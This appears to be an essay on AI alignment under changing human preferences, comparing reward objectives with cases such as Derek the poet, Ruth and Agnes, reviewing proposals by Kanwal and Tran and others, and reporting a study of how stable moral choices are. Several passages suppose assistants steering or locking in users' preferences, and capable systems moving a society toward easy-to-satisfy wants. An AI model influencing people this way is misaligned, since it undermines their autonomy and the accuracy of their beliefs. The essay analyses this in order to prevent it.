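A system that maximizes initial reward can still influence people, even though it gains nothing by changing their ratings. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He hasn't pursued it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it and rate each period of that life at −10.

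An assistant that maximises initial reward will push Derek into poetry and keep him there, because he wanted that at the start. Satisfying his preferences changes them as a side effect. Maximising natural-course reward has the same result, since Derek would have gone on longing to be a poet without the assistant. So does maximising short-sighted reward. Under final reward, the assistant's best plan is to keep Derek writing until just before the end and then stop, so that he admires poets again when he gives the final score. Only under current reward, constrained reward and the every-self test does the assistant reliably leave him alone.

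Carroll and colleagues mark the plans that make Derek a poet as undesirable, but add that this is their own judgement and readers may disagree. Readers can accept every number in the case and still disagree about whether the assistant has failed Derek. He said happiness wasn't the point, and a philosopher who thinks achievement is good for people whatever they feel might say that writing fine poems was worth the misery. A hybrid theorist would answer that the poems do Derek no good if he takes no satisfaction in them.

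### Protecting a preference that has already adapted

Initial reward can also cause preference lock-in, which holds people to the preferences they had at one time. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he still approves of his unhealthy habits of thought. It then encourages those habits, which he would otherwise have later come to question. Retraining the chatbot every few months may not help, because if it has kept Charlie in the same frame of mind, he will tell it the same things again.

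A system can lock someone into their current preferences without trying to persuade them. In a cooking game that the same researchers discuss, a player starts out caring only about delivering soups, but would come to like handling onions if he tried it. A robot partner that maximises his initial reward has an incentive to block his way to the onions. He would then have nothing to complain about, because he would never find out that he could enjoy handling them.

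Agnes, the contented housemaid, is in a similar position before any system arrives. Suppose nobody in her village taught girls like her an instrument, and she enjoys recordings but has no wish to play. She gets the same app as Ruth, and she has the listener's ratings. Initial reward favours five periods of listening, which score 40, and so does natural-course reward, because she would have stayed a listener without the app. Constrained reward also favours listening, since no recording will change her, and short-sighted reward favours it because 8 now is more than 0. The same four objectives kept Ruth's lessons going. They protect whatever preference the system finds when it starts, including one that formed because other options were out of reach.

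The every-self test does no better for Agnes if nothing can turn a listener into a learner. It counts only selves that some course of action could produce, so it leaves out the learner she can't become, and a plan of five periods of listening passes. If a couple of lessons could awaken her interest, the learner would count and would reject that plan. The more thoroughly someone has adapted, the fewer selves there are who could object. A designer could add an unreachable self to the test, and Carroll and colleagues describe how this would make it stricter, but he would first have to decide to count Agnes the pianist and not Agnes the conspiracy theorist.

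### What each objective takes for granted

The table assumes that Agnes can't become a learner.

| Objective | Ruth, who starts as a learner | Agnes, who starts as a listener | Derek | Assumption about whose ratings to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | Listening | Listening | Leave him alone | Each self is right about its own moment, and their scores add up |
| Final | Listening | Listening | Make him a poet, then stop | The last self judges best |
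| Initial | Lessons | Listening | Make him a poet | The first self judges best |
| Natural-course | Lessons | Listening | Make him a poet | Life without the system produces sound preferences |
| Constrained | Lessons | Listening | Leave him alone | The system's influence is never an improvement |
| Short-sighted | Lessons | Listening | Make him a poet | The present self judges best |
| Privileged | Depends on the ratings chosen | Depends on the ratings chosen | Depends on the ratings chosen | One set of ratings is correct |
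| Every-self | At least two lessons | Listening | Leave him alone | Every reachable self has a veto, and inaction is a fair baseline |

The first six objectives each treat someone's ratings as beyond criticism, but they differ about whose. This is close to the view that critics can judge only whether preferences are consistent, but that view gives no reason to choose one of the six over the others. The designer can't choose by looking at the ratings either, because they could be the same for Bob's conversion and for the exercise app.

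Another reason to use final reward is that people often know more at the end. Ruth the listener meets Mill's test of competent judges because she has tried both lessons and recordings, whereas Ruth the learner may never have spent an evening just listening. But the app changed the listener's taste as well as giving her new experience, so her high ratings could reflect either.

The other views of content bear on the choice of a privileged reward. Carroll and colleagues give coherent extrapolated volition as one example of such a reward, along with methods that correct for people's biases. A designer who wants better-informed preferences would have to predict whether a fully informed Ruth would rather be a learner or a listener, and would face Rosati's problem of comparing lives that change what a person loves. Someone who believes that developing a talent is good whether or not a person wants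 to would use the learner's ratings for both women, so Agnes would get five lessons that she rates at 0. A theorist of needs would have little to say about either woman unless listening began to crowd out sleep or work.

The every-self test is less neutral than it looks, because it treats inaction as the baseline and lets any one possible self veto a departure from it. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant to help her stop smoking, and one of the people she could become is a contented smoker who would find the help a nuisance. If that self rates the help below inaction, the help fails the test, even though Ruth asked for it and no other self objects. Economists face the same difficulty when they approve only changes that leave nobody worse off, because this favours the status quo.

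### Judging the change instead of the result

These objectives score what the system does, but none lets a person say directly which changes in herself she would accept. For example, Ruth might be happy to lose interest in the piano because she has discovered the cello, but not because an app wore down her patience. Carroll and colleagues count this omission as a limitation of their model.

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, has argued that designers can fail people by causing illegitimate changes in their values or by preventing legitimate ones. She distinguishes the two kinds of change by the process behind them, particularly by whether the person can still direct and correct how her values develop. Suppose Ruth gives up lessons after a year in which she tried both and found that she would rather listen. Now suppose she gives them up because the app starts a recording whenever she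 sits down to practise. Her final ratings could be the same in both cases, but the change seems to be her own only in the first.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to turn this sort of idea into limits that a system could apply. They argue that people have preferences at several levels, from passing urges to lasting values, and form many of them through the tools they use, so a system will influence people whatever its designers intend. They propose that the system should try to improve a person's well-being under five constraints. It mustn't create too much conflict between her levels of preference, and she should be able to look back and endorse how things went. It must keep its influence on her preferences within bounds, and it mustn't make the factual beliefs behind them less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

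The first two constraints would do little to help Ruth as a learner. Once she had become a contented listener, she would no longer feel torn between practising and relaxing, and she would be glad she had changed. Bob, too, would approve of his conversion afterwards.

To bound influence, Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those she would have had under some baseline. Write Δ(t) for the distance between the two at time t. They require that

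Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t, and ΣΔ(t) ≤ B

where δ is the largest gap allowed at any one time and B is a budget for the whole period. They intend the first limit to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the size of the gap, so it also stops a slow drift that has gone far enough. The second limit counts a lasting change again in every period. If the app leaves Ruth 2 units from where she would otherwise have been, and B is 20, she exceeds the budget in the eleventh period even if the change is a love of Bach that she treasures.

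How much a system influences someone, by this measure, depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. If the baseline is a tutor, an app that makes Ruth as fond of Bach as a good teacher would have made her counts as having no influence on her. That seems sensible, but choosing a tutor as the baseline already involves a judgement about the content of preferences. People accept a teacher's influence partly because they think music is worth learning, and they wouldn't accept a skilled cigarette salesman as the baseline for an app that taught smoking.

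Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints aren't uniquely correct, and that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's present course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. They want the system to pursue well-being that includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing" as well as satisfied preferences.

Of their constraints, the last helps both Ruth and Agnes most. One period of listening would permanently close off the learner's life, so an app unsure what Ruth really wanted would have a reason to hold back. The same uncertainty would be a reason to offer Agnes a lesson. But the designer still has to decide which options matter, because if he only counts them, a thousand new recordings add more than one piano teacher does.

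*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes holding AI systems to the standards of their social roles, which avoids the question of which of a person's selves a system should obey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences vary too much with time and context to guide a general-purpose assistant, which should instead live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Narrower roles have their own standards. If Ruth signed up for an AI piano tutor, it should encourage her through a dull week of scales, as a human tutor would, and respect her decision if she says she wants to stop, whereas a jukebox she bought should play what she asks for.

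This is probably the most practical of the proposals, because people already know much of what tutors, doctors and shop assistants owe them. It also helps Alice's assistant, since a dietician and a waiter should respond differently to her request for a burger. But many roles already include a judgment about what people should want. People expect a doctor to care about health even when a patient doesn't. And the people who negotiate a role may have adapted their preferences to their circumstances. If everyone in Agnes's village thinks that a tutor for housemaids should teach ironing, Agnes may well agree.

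A test of process can therefore be neutral between piano lessons and listening, but it isn't neutral about everything. Anyone who applies it must hold that true beliefs are better than false ones, that people should be able to reconsider, and that some pressures are worse than others. They must also accept that the test would approve a harmful taste if a person acquired it freely and knowingly, and would reject a trick even if it cured Colin of his spite. These judgements are still easier to defend to other people, because those who disagree about whether the piano is worth learning can usually agree that an app shouldn't trick Ruth out of learning it.

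### When everyone's values can change

The problem gets worse if very capable systems serve a whole society and can influence what everyone wants. Systems told to do what people want would then have some freedom to choose their own target. They could move people towards wants that are easy to satisfy, and the people who had changed would see nothing wrong.

Any system useful enough to change how people work and raise children will also change what they care about, so designers can't prevent such systems from affecting values by banning it outright. A ban would work against crude methods such as terror or addiction, which leave visible damage. No upbringing is free of outside influence, so none can serve as a neutral standard. Estimating what people would have wanted in a world without AI gets harder every year, because that world grows less like any that researchers can study.

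Another option is to fix the target at people's values on a certain date. Researchers would have plenty of evidence about those values, but a record of everyone's opinions in 1900 would have contained almost nothing useful about IVF or organ donation, and values fixed today would be just as unhelpful about future inventions. Averaging values over time only delays changes in the target. If the systems follow a ten-year average and people's values shift suddenly, the target moves a tenth of the way in the first year and all the way in ten. Coherent extrapolated volition would be even harder to forecast, because the systems would have to predict their own influence.

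A system could also lock in only intrinsic preferences and let instrumental ones change as people learn. On this view, a man who stops despising foreigners after meeting some has kept his concern for human beings and corrected a belief about who they are. This describes some moral progress well. But people often can't say which of their preferences are intrinsic. Experience can also create new intrinsic preferences, as it would for Sobel if he tasted pineapple, and a lock that prevented this would protect people poorly.

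Refusing to lock in any values is also dangerous, even if people approve of every change. Suppose each generation keeps 95 per cent of the previous generation's values and is content with what changes. After twenty generations about 36 per cent of the original values remain, and after fifty about 8 per cent. The first generation might be horrified by the last. Later generations have lost nothing if the original values were mere habits, but they have made a mistake that none of them can see if some of those values were supported by reasons that hold whatever people want.

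Dearnaley defines human values as evolved preferences, which suggests a standard that changes slowly, that nearly everyone shares, and that later generations could return to. But evolved preferences include the taste for sugar, and they may include a readiness to treat outsiders as less than human. Genetic engineering might also let people change these preferences. Many would want to remove the capacity for cruelty if they could do so safely. A system that refused to help because cruelty was part of human nature would be giving evolved preferences too much weight, and one that agreed to help would need some other basis for deciding which of them to keep.

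I think the most defensible compromise is to hold very little fixed. Designers could treat survival as a constraint, which many people would accept, and protect each generation's ability to understand and reverse what the last one did. Values could then still improve or get worse, and the people who reverse a change will already have been affected by it.

### Telling a change of mind from a slip

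A system has to detect a shift in someone's preferences before it can respond to it. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable people's moral choices are by asking them which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. The researchers invited people to five sessions over about two weeks, with 60 choices in each. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the features reordered and the patients' positions swapped so that people wouldn't recognise the repeats. About 1,400 people took part, and the results cover the 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

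On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient. People who took longer to decide were, if anything, slightly less consistent, so carelessness doesn't seem to fully explain the changes.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the trend was weak (a correlation of −0.12). Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, while others kept using many but changed how much weight they gave them.

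The researchers trained a separate neural network on each participant's answers and tested it on answers it hadn't seen. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unsteady in both their answers and their fitted models than for the 147 who were steady in both. Part of that gap is unavoidable, since no system can predict a choice that a person makes more or less at random. But for the unsteady group, predictions also tended to get worse with time after training, which suggests that some of these people's preferences really were changing.

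The data don't show why people's answers change. If someone considers five features on Monday and only two on Friday because she is tired, a hospital should prefer her Monday answers, but if she has worked out what she thinks matters, it should prefer her Friday ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that engineers have methods for both situations, such as giving more weight to recent choices or treating some answers as noise, but they have to know which situation they are in. A person who gives two different answers to the same pair within an hour probably hasn't changed her moral views, so comparing reversals within a session with reversals between sessions would help separate slips from changes of mind.

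Keswani and colleagues conclude that learning people's choices isn't enough and that systems should also learn their reasons. That is good advice, but people can invent reasons afterwards, as Maurice might to justify his circular preferences about holidays. The study's participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions over a couple of weeks. Doctors' preferences might be more stable, and anyone's might change much more over ten years.

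### What a designer can defend now

Even while philosophers disagree, designers can take several steps that most views about the content of preferences would support. The simplest is to ask people in advance what should happen if their preferences change. When Alice tells her assistant to refuse requests for fast food, it could ask whether the refusal should be permanent or whether she can cancel it after waiting a day. If she agreed to the delay beforehand, it would respect both her original decision and her later wish to cancel it. The assistant should ask on different days and when Alice is in different moods, and designers should vary the wording, because, as Kanwal and Tran stress, the way someone asks about a preference helps to form it.

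Designers can also tell people what they know about a system's effects. If most people who start with recordings give up their lessons within a month, the app should tell Ruth before it plays the first one. This applies Colburn's idea of a covert cause. If Ruth still prefers to listen after hearing this, her new taste has passed a test that the fox's contempt for grapes would fail. Disclosure won't always protect her, since people can know exactly how an app affects them and keep using it.

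Keeping a change reversible protects people when nobody can yet say whether it is an improvement. The app could save Ruth's place in the course and offer her a lesson at intervals she has chosen. But the experiment on X suggests that a designer shouldn't assume people will go back just because they can. A company could first try a feature on a small group of volunteers, withdraw it and see whether their preferences return. This precaution matters less where almost everyone agrees that a change is good, as with learning to read, which is very hard to reverse.

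Companies have commercial reasons to skip all this, and Carroll and colleagues note that those incentives will often conflict with users' well-being. Kanwal and Tran propose that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a piano app would face lighter requirements than an AI companion that someone talks to every evening.

Finally, designers should measure more than satisfaction. They could ask users to rate the same things before and after several months of using the system, and compare their answers with those of similar people who didn't use it. They could also check whether users' beliefs had become more or less accurate, and whether users would take an alternative if someone offered it.

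If Ruth asked an assistant to help her stop smoking, the measurements would include how many cigarettes she smokes, what she believes about her lungs, and how pleased she is. If she is happier but smokes just as much and now underestimates the danger, the assistant has made her feel better instead of helping her quit. But if she knows the risks, had good help available, and decided with a clear head that she would rather smoke, none of these measurements would show that anything had gone wrong. A designer who still wanted the assistant to press her to quit would have to say which standard he was using to judge what she wants, and defend it to her.
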